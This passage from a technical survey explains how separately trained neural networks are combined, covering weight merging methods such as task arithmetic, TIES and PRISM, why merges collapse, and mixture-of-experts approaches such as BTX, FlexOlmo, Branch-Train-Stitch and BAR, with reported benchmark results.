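A specialist's *task vector* is its weights minus the base model's weights, so it lists how much training changed each weight. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues proposed *task arithmetic*, which adds the task vectors of several specialists to their common base model:

merged = base + λ × Σ (specialist − base)

The scale factor λ controls how far the merged model moves from the base. With M specialists, λ = 1/M gives the plain average of their weights. A larger λ keeps more of each specialist's change but moves the merged model further from any weights that training produced.

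This makes λ risky to set. Tam and colleagues merged 24 specialized image-classification models whose base model was 60.8% accurate on their tasks. Plain averaging, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.04, scored 63.2%. Task arithmetic scored 62.9% with λ at 0.1, 36.2% at 0.3 and 2.5% at 0.5.

### When two task vectors conflict

Suppose a network has only two weights, and two specialists changed them as follows:

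| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A's change | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Specialist B's change | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| TIES | +0.8 | +0.4 |

Both specialists moved the second weight in the same direction, so averaging gives a reasonable compromise. Their changes to the first weight nearly cancel, so the merged model keeps that weight close to its base value and loses most of what each specialist learned there.

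Yadav and colleagues designed TIES in 2023 to deal with such conflicts. It has three steps:

1. In each task vector, set the smallest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average only the changes in that direction, and multiply by a scale factor.

In the example, neither specialist's change is small enough to drop and the scale factor is 1. On the first weight, the positive change is larger than the negative one (0.8 against 0.6), so TIES keeps A's change in full and discards B's. This puts the weight at A's value and 1.4 away from B's, whereas averaging left it 0.7 away from each. The sign rule avoids a compromise that may suit neither skill, but it can harm the skill whose change it discards.

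Other rules differ in how they weigh the changes and in what they need:

| Rule | How it combines the specialists | What it needs besides their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | Gives every specialist equal weight | Nothing |
| Task arithmetic | Adds the task vectors and scales the sum | Base model, data for choosing λ |
| TIES | Drops small and outvoted changes | Base model; data for tuning is optional |
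| DARE | Drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate | Base model, data for tuning |
| Fisher merging | Favours the specialist whose predictions depend most on that weight | Statistics from each specialist's data |
| RegMean | Finds weights that best reproduce each layer's outputs in the specialists | Statistics from each specialist's data |
| MaTS | Like RegMean, with a finer estimate of which changes matter to each task | Statistics from each specialist's data |

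People who publish fine-tuned models rarely publish these statistics, which Tam and colleagues suggest is why few practitioners use the last three rules.

### Why adding weights can work at all

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two useful weight changes together may not produce a useful model. It is more likely to when both changes come from fine-tuning the same base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and the resulting models tend to stay in one region of low loss, where the loss doesn't rise much along a straight line between any two of them.

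*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* gives a bound that shows the role of distance. For the average of two models A and B,

loss(average) ≤ ½ [loss(A) + loss(B)] + (C/8) × ‖A − B‖²

Here C is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss, and ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples the last term, so the bound is useful only for specialists whose weights are close together.

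Even then, the bound does not guarantee that the merged model keeps all of a specialist's skill. Suppose A is a mathematics specialist, B is a programming specialist, and the loss is the error on mathematics problems. If A and B are very close, the bound guarantees that the merged model's loss is no worse than about halfway between A's and B's, so the merged model could still be worse at mathematics than A.

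Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues described such a condition in 2023 and called it *weight disentanglement*. It holds when adding a task vector changes the network's output on that task's inputs but not on the other tasks' inputs. Adding both vectors then gives a model that acts like A on mathematics and like B on programming. They also found that training a linear approximation of the network around the base model made task vectors easier to combine. Disentanglement explains how a merged model retains both skills, but it assumes that each input belongs to one task, so it doesn't determine what the model does with a problem that needs mathematics and programming at once.

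### Tests on unseen combinations

Tam and colleagues' grid of categories and styles tests such problems directly. They built a similar grid for language, with five specialists that each learned one task in one language. For example, one learned question answering in English and another learned to judge inferences in Arabic, and the merged model then had to answer questions in Arabic. These are the scores on the pairs used in training and on the unseen pairs:

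| Model | Images, trained | Images, unseen | Language, trained | Language, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Simple averaging | 63.2 | 60.7 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.8 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 18.1 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 |
| MaTS | 66.4 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Joint training | 78.6 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 18.8 |

On unseen image pairs, the best merged model scored 2.1 points above the base model, while the jointly trained model scored 4.4 points below it. About two-thirds of the merged model's 6.5-point lead over the jointly trained model therefore came from the harm that joint training did, and a small part came from combining skills. On the trained pairs, the best merged model achieved only 31% of joint training's improvement.

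The conflict between retention and composition in language is clearest with Fisher merging, which had the best score in the table on unseen pairs but hardly improved on the base model on trained pairs. Tam and colleagues suggest that combining a task with a new language is harder than combining a category with a new drawing style. The joint model's result supports this, since it also scored below the base model on unseen pairs.

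The table omits TIES because its published scores on unseen language pairs are inconsistent. In one set of results, it scored 17.5, below the base model. In another, its score fell from 26.1 to 20.0 as its scale factor rose from 0.1 to 1.0, while its score on the trained pairs rose from 47.0 to 50.0. If the second set is right, moving further from the base model improved the trained skills but made the merged model worse at combining them.

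Merging more image specialists lowered accuracy on trained pairs and raised it on unseen pairs. With simple averaging, accuracy on trained pairs fell from 68.9% with two specialists to 63.1% with 23. On unseen pairs it rose from 57.2% to 60.6%, passing the base model's score with more than five specialists. Both trends levelled off after about ten specialists. Some of the rise on unseen pairs reflects wider coverage rather than better combination, because the unseen test set stayed the same throughout and a merge of two specialists faced many categories that neither had trained on. For language specialists, simple averaging stayed below the base model on unseen pairs whether it combined two specialists or all five.

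Merging did best in image generation. Images from several merged models matched their prompts better than images from the jointly trained model, on both trained and unseen pairs, but the differences were small. On unseen pairs, the prompt-matching score was 31.6 for the base model, 32.2 for joint training and 32.8 for simple averaging.

### Small gains and severe losses in language models

Research on merging larger language models has reached conclusions that seem hard to reconcile. The most optimistic is Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained nine specialists in mathematics, science and programming from each of several base models, using the same recipe every time, and evaluated 10,866 merges. The base models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The average loss on held-out text closely followed a simple formula:

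loss = floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of merged specialists, and the floor is the loss the merged model approaches as k grows. A is the size of the possible improvement, and b is a small correction. Larger base models had lower floors. Merging six of the nine specialists was enough for 90% of the total improvement. The merging rule mattered little once the merge included about eight specialists.

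Averaging explains the formula's 1/k term if the specialists stay near the base. Each task vector is a shared direction plus a deviation from it. Averaging k vectors keeps the shared part and divides the variance of the deviations by k. The loss added by the deviations is proportional to that variance, so it also falls as 1/k.

The formula describes how well a merged model predicts text in the nine domains. It doesn't cover composed tasks. Scores on ordinary benchmarks were noisier and tended to level off after about three specialists.

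Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, used specialists that other people had trained and published. They took four base models with 12 fine-tuned versions each, merged random groups of these versions by six methods, and averaged the results over 16 general benchmarks. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their own base model. Task arithmetic beat the base in every merge of six or more, by an average of about one point with all 12. One variant, which strengthens the weaker parts of the combined change, gained about as much with all 12 but often fell below the base in smaller merges. The other methods gained less or lowered the scores.

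Task arithmetic also beat the best single fine-tuned version for three of the four base models. For two of those three, though, the fine-tuned version scored below the base model, so it was easy to beat.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They merged groups of eight specialists, each trained on one language-understanding task. Averaging lowered the specialists' accuracy by 14% to 29%, depending on the base model. In another experiment, they merged 25 random groups of eight from a public collection of small weight updates. In two-thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30%.

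The losses varied widely across tasks. With a base model of 14 billion weights, averaging reduced accuracy on judging the sentiment of film reviews from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. Random guessing would score about 50% on WNLI, so the merged model must have given mostly opposite or unusable answers. Statistical tests linked the size of the loss strongly to the task and not to the merging method.

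### How far the specialists had moved

Part of the disagreement comes from different baselines. Cao and colleagues compared each merged model with the specialist for the task, whereas Hitit and colleagues mainly compared theirs with the base model. A merged model can beat its base and still fall far short of its specialists, as simple averaging did on the language pairs used for training in Tam and colleagues' study.

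Most of the remaining disagreement fits a single explanation, which is that merging works when the specialists have moved only a short way from the base. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested this idea most directly. They compute a score from the task vectors before merging:

score = c × √(I / K)

K is the number of specialists and c is a multiplier applied to the averaged task vector. I is the variance of the specialists' changes to a weight, averaged over the weights. In the two-weight example, the variance is 0.49 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, so I is 0.25. With c = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × √0.125, or about 0.18. If every change were ten times smaller, the score would be ten times lower, even though the signs would conflict just as much.

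Lee and colleagues applied the score to 22 merges and called a merge destructive if it fell more than ten points below the base model on six general benchmarks or could no longer predict ordinary text. Seven were destructive, and the other 15 stayed within a point of the base or improved on it. These are some of the results:

| Specialists merged | Score × 1,000 | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
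| Japanese and biomedicine | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics and code | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Mathematics and finance | 0.65 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics and chat | 0.23 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Code, and code with instructions | 0.19 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Reasoning and instruction following | 0.09 | 59.3 | 62.6 |
| Mathematics, code and instruction following | 0.04 | 68.0 | 68.6 |

Every merge that scored above 1.9 on this scale was destructive. The last row shows especially clearly that distance matters. Before merging, Lee and colleagues shrink every task vector to the length of the shortest one, so adding an instruction-following model with a short task vector also shrank the mathematics and code vectors. This made a merge that had lost 18.5 points harmless.

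In a controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion words or word-parts, merging the two did no harm. The researchers then continued training at five times the learning rate, after which merging lowered performance by 20.3 points. Testing each specialist alone would not have revealed the problem, because both had improved at predicting text in their own domains.

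Distance from the base model also explains the milder findings. Wang, Gu and colleagues' explanation of their formula assumes that the specialists stay near the base. In Hitit and colleagues' experiments, task arithmetic in effect averaged the task vectors and kept the merged model close to the base. The two most harmful methods moved it several times further away.

Cao and colleagues found that their measures of conflict between weights did not predict which pairs of specialists would merge badly. This seems to contradict the account above, but all of these measures were ratios or angles, which don't show how far the weights moved. Lee and colleagues likewise found that disagreement about signs did not help predict failure, but the size of the changes ranked destructive merges above harmless ones almost perfectly.

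The distance between the specialists' *hidden states* (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) did predict the losses in Cao and colleagues' experiments. If two specialists' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, no merged model can be closer than Δ/2 to both. The WNLI specialist was far from nearly all the others. Nobody measured distance in weights in these experiments, so it is unknown whether that would also have predicted the losses.

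This means the skills most worth adding are the hardest to merge. A skill new to the base model may need a change to the weights large enough to make the merge fail, while one the model partly has needs only a small change. This fits Rahamim and colleagues' finding that skills the base model partly has survive merging best.

### What a repair recovers

Lee and colleagues also propose a repair called PRISM, which averages the task vectors, then drops every change below a threshold and reduces the others by the same amount. The threshold is higher in layers where the specialists disagree more. For the merge of mathematics and code, PRISM raised the average on the six general benchmarks from 49.5 to 67.8, just below the base model's 68.0.

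PRISM works mainly by undoing most of the merge. Its change to the base model is only 2.2% as long as the plain average. Shrinking the plain average to that length, with no threshold, gave 68.1. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, PRISM scored slightly higher than this simpler method (65.9 against 62.2), and the base model scored 62.8.

Repairing the merged model mostly did not restore the specialists' skills. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the mathematics specialist scored 53.6, the plain merge 5.8 and the repaired merge 30.2. A user who needs the specialist's mathematical ability still has to run the specialist or combine the models another way.

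### Robot policies

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MergeVLA*, merged vision-language-action models for robots that had been trained on separate groups of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household object handling. Every standard merging method they tried produced a model that never completed a task.

They traced this to two causes. In the part of the model that processes images and instructions, about three-quarters of the weights mattered to exactly one task, so merging mixed in many changes that were irrelevant or harmful to the others. Each specialist had trained the part that produces movements from scratch, so its final layers differed sharply between specialists. Fixing only the first part still gave a success rate of zero. Small errors matter more in robot control than in text because a gripper that closes slightly off target can ruin a whole attempt.

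MergeVLA changes the model's design so that more of its weights can be merged. Fu and colleagues removed the layers that spread task-specific information through the movement network and averaged most of what was left. Each task keeps its own final block and a mask that switches off merged changes unsuited to that task. At the start of an episode, a router selects a mask and a final block based on the scene. The system succeeded in 90.2% of LIBERO episodes and 90.0% of trials on a real robot arm, which Fu and colleagues describe as comparable to or better than the separate specialists.

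This is strong evidence of retention but weaker evidence of composition, because the router selects one task's components at the start. A job that uses two of the skills in turn would need something to switch between them, and the hand-offs could fail, as in any other chain.

### Merging compared with joint training

In Tam and colleagues' experiments, joint training did much better than merging on trained pairs in classification and language, but merging did better on unseen image pairs. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, joint training also kept far more of the translation specialists' gains than merging did.

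Wang, Gu and colleagues report that merging comes close to joint fine-tuning on their measure of loss while using almost no computing time. That computing time can cover only the merging step, not the training of the nine specialists.

Merging is easier to justify when developers expect to update skills one at a time. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026) used merging to convert existing language models to a design that needs less computation on long texts. They made several copies of one converted model, trained each to imitate the original in one domain, such as mathematics or code, and then averaged the copies' weights. A developer can improve the mathematics copy and average again without retraining the others.

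The merged model came closer to the original at writing solutions and programs than models from earlier conversion methods did. Those methods also used different network designs, so we can't attribute the whole gain to merging. The same procedure can train a single model on all the domains, and comparing that model with the merged one, using equal data, would isolate the effect of merging. Repeated updates may also improve a specialist but move it too far from the base to merge, a risk that Lee and colleagues' Japanese and biomedical models illustrate. The whole merged model therefore needs testing after every update.

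### Spotting a failing merge

Before merging, the builder should confirm that all the specialists come from the same base model, then measure the length of each task vector and compute Lee and colleagues' score. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion weights. A high score is a good reason not to average the weights at full strength.

A merge with a low score can still be harmful. Lee and colleagues predicted the outcomes of 14 merges in advance and got 12 right. Both errors were merges that they expected to be harmless but that lost about 30 points. One of these scored lower than some harmless merges, so no threshold would have separated the harmful merges from the harmless ones.

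The score covers a merge as a whole, so it can't show which skill will suffer. To find that out, the builder can run every specialist on a few examples from each task and compare their hidden states, as Cao and colleagues did with five examples per task. In one group of eight tasks, this comparison identified a task that lost 71% of its score in the merge. When they replaced it with tasks closer to the rest, the worst loss in the group fell to 18–19%. The drop is partly due to removing the task that had failed, but it also shows that the other seven could merge without a collapse.

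The builder should start with a small λ and raise it gradually, comparing the merged model with both the base model and the specialist on each skill at every step, because an average could hide a failure like the one on WNLI. If the score stays near the base model's at small λ and then drops sharply, there may be no λ that keeps the skills. Merging one, two and four specialists first can also save work, because Wang, Gu and colleagues could predict the loss for up to nine specialists from those three points.

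The tests should require the model to write out answers, since multiple-choice questions can miss serious damage. One variant of PRISM kept the surviving changes at full size instead of reducing them. It scored 19.2 points lower than PRISM on written arithmetic problems and up to 28.6 points lower on programming, but an average of only 1.4 points lower on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores also depend on the prompt format. The plain merge of mathematics and code solved 13.4% of HumanEval problems with simple prompts and none in the format that the model's developers use.

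Composed tasks need to be tested separately at each value of λ, because in Tam and colleagues' language experiments, the merge that scored best on trained tasks scored below the base model on new combinations.

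## Routing each input to separately trained experts

Merging tends to fail when the specialists' weights have moved far from the base model. A *mixture of experts* avoids most of this problem by keeping the specialized weights in separate subnetworks, called *experts*, within one model. A small *router* selects which experts process each token. The weights for mathematics and programming can then differ widely, as long as the router sends each token to suitable experts.

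Many of the largest language models are mixtures of experts, but they don't show that independently trained skills combine into general competence. Their developers normally train the experts and the router together, so each expert has only worked alongside the others. Evidence about independent skills has to come from the few models whose developers trained the experts separately and joined them afterwards.

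### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. *Attention* lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward network* then processes each token on its own. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them, called experts E₁ to E_N. All tokens still use the same attention.

The router multiplies the token's hidden state x by a small matrix to get one score per expert, then converts the scores into probabilities p₁ to p_N that sum to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

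y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Suppose the router assigns four experts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. The layer runs the first two and returns 0.5 E₁(x) + 0.3 E₂(x). Some models first rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. The router chooses again for every token in every layer, so a single answer can draw on all the experts.

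Routing is attractive because a model can have many weights and still need little compute to run. In *EMO*, for example, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights that uses about 1 billion of them for each token.

Training can go wrong in a way peculiar to this design. An expert that the router never picks gets no training signal, so it doesn't improve, and the router has no reason to start picking it. To prevent such *dead experts*, developers usually add a load-balancing loss:

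balance loss = N × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. If the router uses four experts equally, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If it sends every token to the same expert with certainty, the loss is 4. The trainer multiplies this loss by a small constant and adds it to the ordinary loss. The penalty doesn't depend on what the tokens are about, so it doesn't directly encourage the router to use one expert per subject.

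### What jointly trained experts specialize in

*The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that the same few experts dominated in almost every subject, rather than one expert handling biology and another law. The study gave three mixture-of-experts models exam questions from nine subject areas and recorded the router's probabilities. This "standing committee" of experts had two to five members per layer and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight. In OLMoE, a small open model that uses eight experts per token, two subjects shared on average more than seven of their top eight experts.

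Switching off the committee in a single layer of another model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers reported in detail. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not systematically test switching off other experts that were used equally often. The drop may therefore only mean that a layer fails when it loses most of what it normally uses.

In *The Expert Strikes Back* (April 2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee described much narrower roles. They collected the 20 passages in which each expert's output was largest and had a language model describe the expert's role in one sentence. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas, and another completes jargon from the rules of role-playing games. A second language model could usually predict from the description whether a new passage would activate the expert.

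Herbst and colleagues also wrote test sentences from the descriptions, such as one in which "the" should trigger an expert that promotes the word "room". In most of these sentences, the intended expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. When a sentence was written for a different expert, the router did not select the expert being tested 80% of the time. They concluded that experts specialize in small tasks rather than in broad subjects or particular words.

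In October, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argued in *RouterInterp* that each expert has many such tasks, most of them unrelated. They used an auxiliary network to break the model's hidden states into recognizable features, such as a topic or a grammatical construction, and found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick each expert. Then they sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it covered a single coherent subject, and into about 17 if they were a random selection. The average was 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

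Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce this mixture. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing may also contribute. A small batch of text covers only a few subjects, so the router has to spread each subject across the experts to keep them all in use.

### How these findings can all be right

All three studies included OLMoE, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The studies also measured different things. Wang, Xu and colleagues read the router's probabilities at the last token of each question and averaged them over whole subjects. That token is probably much the same in a biology question as in a law question, so this method mainly picks up what the subjects have in common. When they looked at individual words, they found that the committee handled question words and articles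 such as "which" and "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

Herbst and colleagues examined the passages where an expert's output was largest. This shows the task in which the expert matters most, but reveals little about what else it does. Lasy and colleagues looked for everything that predicts the router's choice, which produces a longer and more varied list. For example, an expert might run on "the" in every subject, have its largest effect when closing a LaTeX bracket, and also run on drug doses and chess moves. A search for experts used in every subject would put it on the committee, Herbst's method would label it a bracket closer, and Lasy's would list several unrelated topics.

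Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, support this reading with measurements of individual neurons inside experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most in each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15% to 24%. Neurons therefore specialize by subject, but the neurons for a subject are spread across experts that also do other work. The experts in an ordinary mixture of experts can't be treated as removable skills, because taking one out removes parts of many skills.

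### Making experts separable during joint training

EMO changes the training so that groups of experts become separable. For each document, it averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and selects a pool of the experts with the highest averages. The router can then send the document's tokens only to experts in that pool. The documents have no subject labels, but each one usually stays on one subject, so related documents come to use similar pools. The pool size varies at random during training, so the finished model can run with pools of different sizes.

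Wang, Bhagia and Min had to balance the experts' load across many documents at once. Balancing it across only a few made training unstable and pushed each document's tokens towards different experts, which defeated the purpose of the pool.

After training on a trillion tokens, EMO was tested on individual subjects with only the experts most relevant to each subject. With 25% of the experts left, its score fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard model of the same design. With 12.5% left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. With all its experts, EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests and slightly higher on the fifth.

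A builder can therefore get a model that can be split by subject, but EMO's experts also learned together, with a shared router and shared attention. Splitting a model this way doesn't test whether one can be assembled from separate parts. In one small attempt at assembly, Wang, Bhagia and Min removed 32 of the 128 experts, trained them further as a separate model and put them back. The full model improved, but it didn't perform as well as the 32 experts did on their own.

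### Combining whole models by their predictions

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained the parts separately from an early stage. They trained one "seed" model on mixed text, made a copy for each domain, such as legal opinions or scientific papers, and trained every copy on its own domain without any communication between them. The combined system runs the copies side by side and averages their predictions:

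p(next token) = Σ p(next token from specialist j) × p(domain j, given the text so far)

The second factor depends mainly on how well each specialist has predicted the text so far. If the legal specialist has predicted a document best, its next prediction gets the most weight.

The main comparison gave every system the same number of training steps. The results use *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each model had 1.3 billion weights:

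| System | Eight training domains | Eight new domains |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Eight models, each trained on a random share of the data | 17.4 | 20.4 |
| Eight domain specialists | 13.0 | 16.3 |

The eight specialists have 10.4 billion weights in total, eight times as many as the single model. Size alone doesn't explain their advantage, because the eight models trained on random shares of the data are just as large and did worse than the single model. In a later run, 64 smaller specialists matched a 1.3-billion-weight model that took 2.5 times as much computing to train.

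The improvement on new domains is modest evidence for the third claim, better performance on unfamiliar material, although the test measured text prediction rather than problem solving. The specialists were also not fully independent, because half of the training steps went into the seed model, which learned from all eight domains. Specialists that started from random weights did nearly as well on the training domains (13.3) but clearly worse on the new ones (17.8). The shared start therefore supplied much of the ability to handle unfamiliar text.

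### Turning specialists into experts

Running every specialist in full takes a lot of compute and doesn't produce a single network that a developer can train further. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *Branch-Train-MiX* (BTX). They trained copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, then combined the feed-forward networks of the three specialists and the original model into one mixture of experts, with two experts active per token. They averaged the other weights, including attention, and trained the whole network on pooled data for another 80 billion tokens.

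These are the average scores over mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and a broad exam:

| System | Average |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.7 |
| Specialists combined by their predictions | 43.4 |
| One ordinary network, joint training on the same data | 44.5 |
| Mixture of experts, joint training on the same data | 46.3 |
| Mixture of experts, joint training with similar compute | 47.3 |
| BTX | 47.9 |

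BTX kept about 95% of the specialists' gains in mathematics, code and knowledge, but a jointly trained mixture of the same size did almost as well with similar computing. Most of BTX's 3.4-point lead over the ordinary network therefore comes from its larger design, and about half a point comes from separate training. Separate training is also faster because the runs don't have to communicate. BTX processed more than twice as many tokens as the jointly trained mixture with slightly less computing.

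The last stage trained all the weights together, which casts doubt on whether the skills were independent. But in a shorter experiment, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the specialists' feed-forward networks during this pooled training, and the average score hardly changed. The pooled training seems mainly to have taught the router and repaired the averaged attention weights.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) removes the joint training stage. It is designed for organizations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each contributor trains a new expert beside a frozen copy of the original one, with the attention and other shared layers also frozen. Because all the experts learn to work with the same frozen components, a router based on the domains of the data can join them without further joint training. Adding the contributors' experts to one trained on public data improved results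 by a relative 41% on average. The combined model beat earlier merging methods by 10.1% and also did better than a standard mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computing. A user can leave out any contributor's expert at any time.

### A composed task: mathematics in Russian

None of these results tests whether two specialists can work together on one problem. Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in their work on *Branch-Train-Stitch* (*BTS*). Their method keeps the specialists whole and frozen, and adds small "stitch" layers that pass information between them as they process a token. Normally the seed model acts as a hub, and the stitch layers alternate between mixing the specialists' hidden states into the hub's and sending the hub's state back to the specialists. With three specialists, the stitch layers held 264 million of the system's 11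 billion weights, and training them took 15 billion tokens. The system averaged 28.1 on standard benchmarks, against 27.4 for a version of BTX that ran all its experts.

For the composed task, Zhang and colleagues joined only a mathematics specialist and a Russian specialist, then tested the result on school mathematics problems in Russian. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| System | English problems | Russian problems |
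|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Mathematics specialist | 20.5 | 10.8 |
| Russian specialist | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Specialists combined by their predictions | 20.5 | 9.6 |
| Router that picks one specialist per question | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Seed model, further trained on Russian mathematics | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Branch-Train-Stitch | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| BTX, all experts active | 17.6 | 17.6 |

Combining the specialists' predictions gave the same score as the mathematics specialist on English problems and the same score as the Russian specialist on Russian problems. This method seems to have weighted the specialists by language, so the mathematics specialist contributed little when the problem was in Russian. The router that picks one specialist matched the Russian specialist's score on both sets, apparently because it chose that specialist every time.

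Before the test, Zhang and colleagues trained the connections between the specialists on 2 billion tokens of Russian mathematics. The two systems that connect the specialists internally then did better than either specialist, and better than the seed model after the same further training. The paper calls this data "essential" because all the combined models did poorly on the composed task without it. The specialists' skills helped the systems learn the combination, but the systems still needed training on it. Branch-Train-Stitch's lead over the further-trained seed model was only two points, or five questions in a test of 250.

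The Russian mathematics score fell from 16.0 to 11.6 when information could flow in only one direction between the two specialists, but the equivalent restriction in the larger system slightly raised its average on ordinary benchmarks.

### BAR: separate experts for the later stages of training

FlexOlmo's experts learned by predicting text. An assistant also needs to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems, which developers usually teach later by other methods. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the separate training of experts to these later stages of training with a method called Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR). They started with a version of Olmo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, that had already been trained as a chat assistant. They added four skills to it: mathematics, code, tool use (calling outside programs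 in a set format) and safety (refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones).

BAR has three stages:

1. Train each expert separately, in a small mixture with just two experts. One is the original model's feed-forward network, which stays frozen as an "anchor". The other is new and learns the skill.
2. Put the anchor and the four new experts into one model. Where the separate runs changed the shared layers in different ways, average the changed weights.
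3. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on 5% of the fine-tuning examples from all the domains.

The first stage consists of up to three kinds of training: *mid-training*, which continues pretraining on a large body of text about the domain, then supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and finally reinforcement learning. More of the shared layers become trainable at each step:

| Training step | Experts that use it | Shared layers that can change |
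|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All four | The layers that read in and write out tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | All, including attention |

Morrison and colleagues first tried freezing all the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, but this didn't work. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the token layers frozen and 46.4 with them trainable, because it had to learn new tokens that mark the start and end of a tool call. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, the reward didn't rise while the shared layers were frozen. Morrison and colleagues suggest that a model can store new knowledge in its feed-forward networks, but that new behaviour also requires changes to attention.

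The experts also needed general examples mixed into their fine-tuning data. Without them, the mathematics expert's chat score after fine-tuning was 15.7 instead of 40.9. The experts trained separately, but their data partly overlapped.

### Reading BAR's results

Morrison and colleagues tested the combined model on 19 benchmarks in seven categories and averaged the category scores:

| Model | Overall score |
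|---|---|
| Weight merging, with mid-training | 6.5 |
| Initial model | 31.3 |
| Weight merging, without mid-training | 36.9 |
| Further training of the initial model on the new domains | 45.3 |
| BTX | 46.7 |
| Retraining on all domains, without mid-training | 47.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| Retraining on all domains, with mid-training | 50.5 |

Merging the specialists' weights after mid-training produced a model that barely worked, probably because those weights had diverged too far. BTX, which used the same data and training steps as BAR but no shared anchor, did better than BAR in mathematics and tool use but much worse in code. Morrison and colleagues think BTX's fully independent specialists performed better individually but were harder to combine.

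BAR's lead over the model retrained without mid-training is less impressive than it looks, because BAR's mathematics and code experts did have mid-training. The fairer comparison is with the last row, where joint training is 1.4 points ahead. The scores by category are more informative than the averages:

| Category | Initial model | Expert for that skill | BAR | Retrained, with mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
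| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | – | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | – | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | – | 38.7 | 43.2 |

BAR scores within a point of every expert on the four skills it was built for, a recovery rate of 99%. This is one of the best retention results for any method of combining separately trained language models.

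Scores for knowledge and reasoning, which fall outside those four skills, hardly changed from the initial model, so learning mathematics, code and tool use did not make the model noticeably better at other kinds of problem. Separate training may not be the cause, since the retrained model didn't improve much there either. No category requires two of the new skills at once, so BAR's scores don't test the second claim.

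The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, although the anchor was supposed to preserve the original model's abilities. Most of the loss happened before the experts were joined, since each expert alone already scored between 38.1 and 42.5. The retrained models also scored lower on chat, but their loss was only about half as large. This decline doesn't show in the overall score because four of its seven categories are the skills BAR was trained on.

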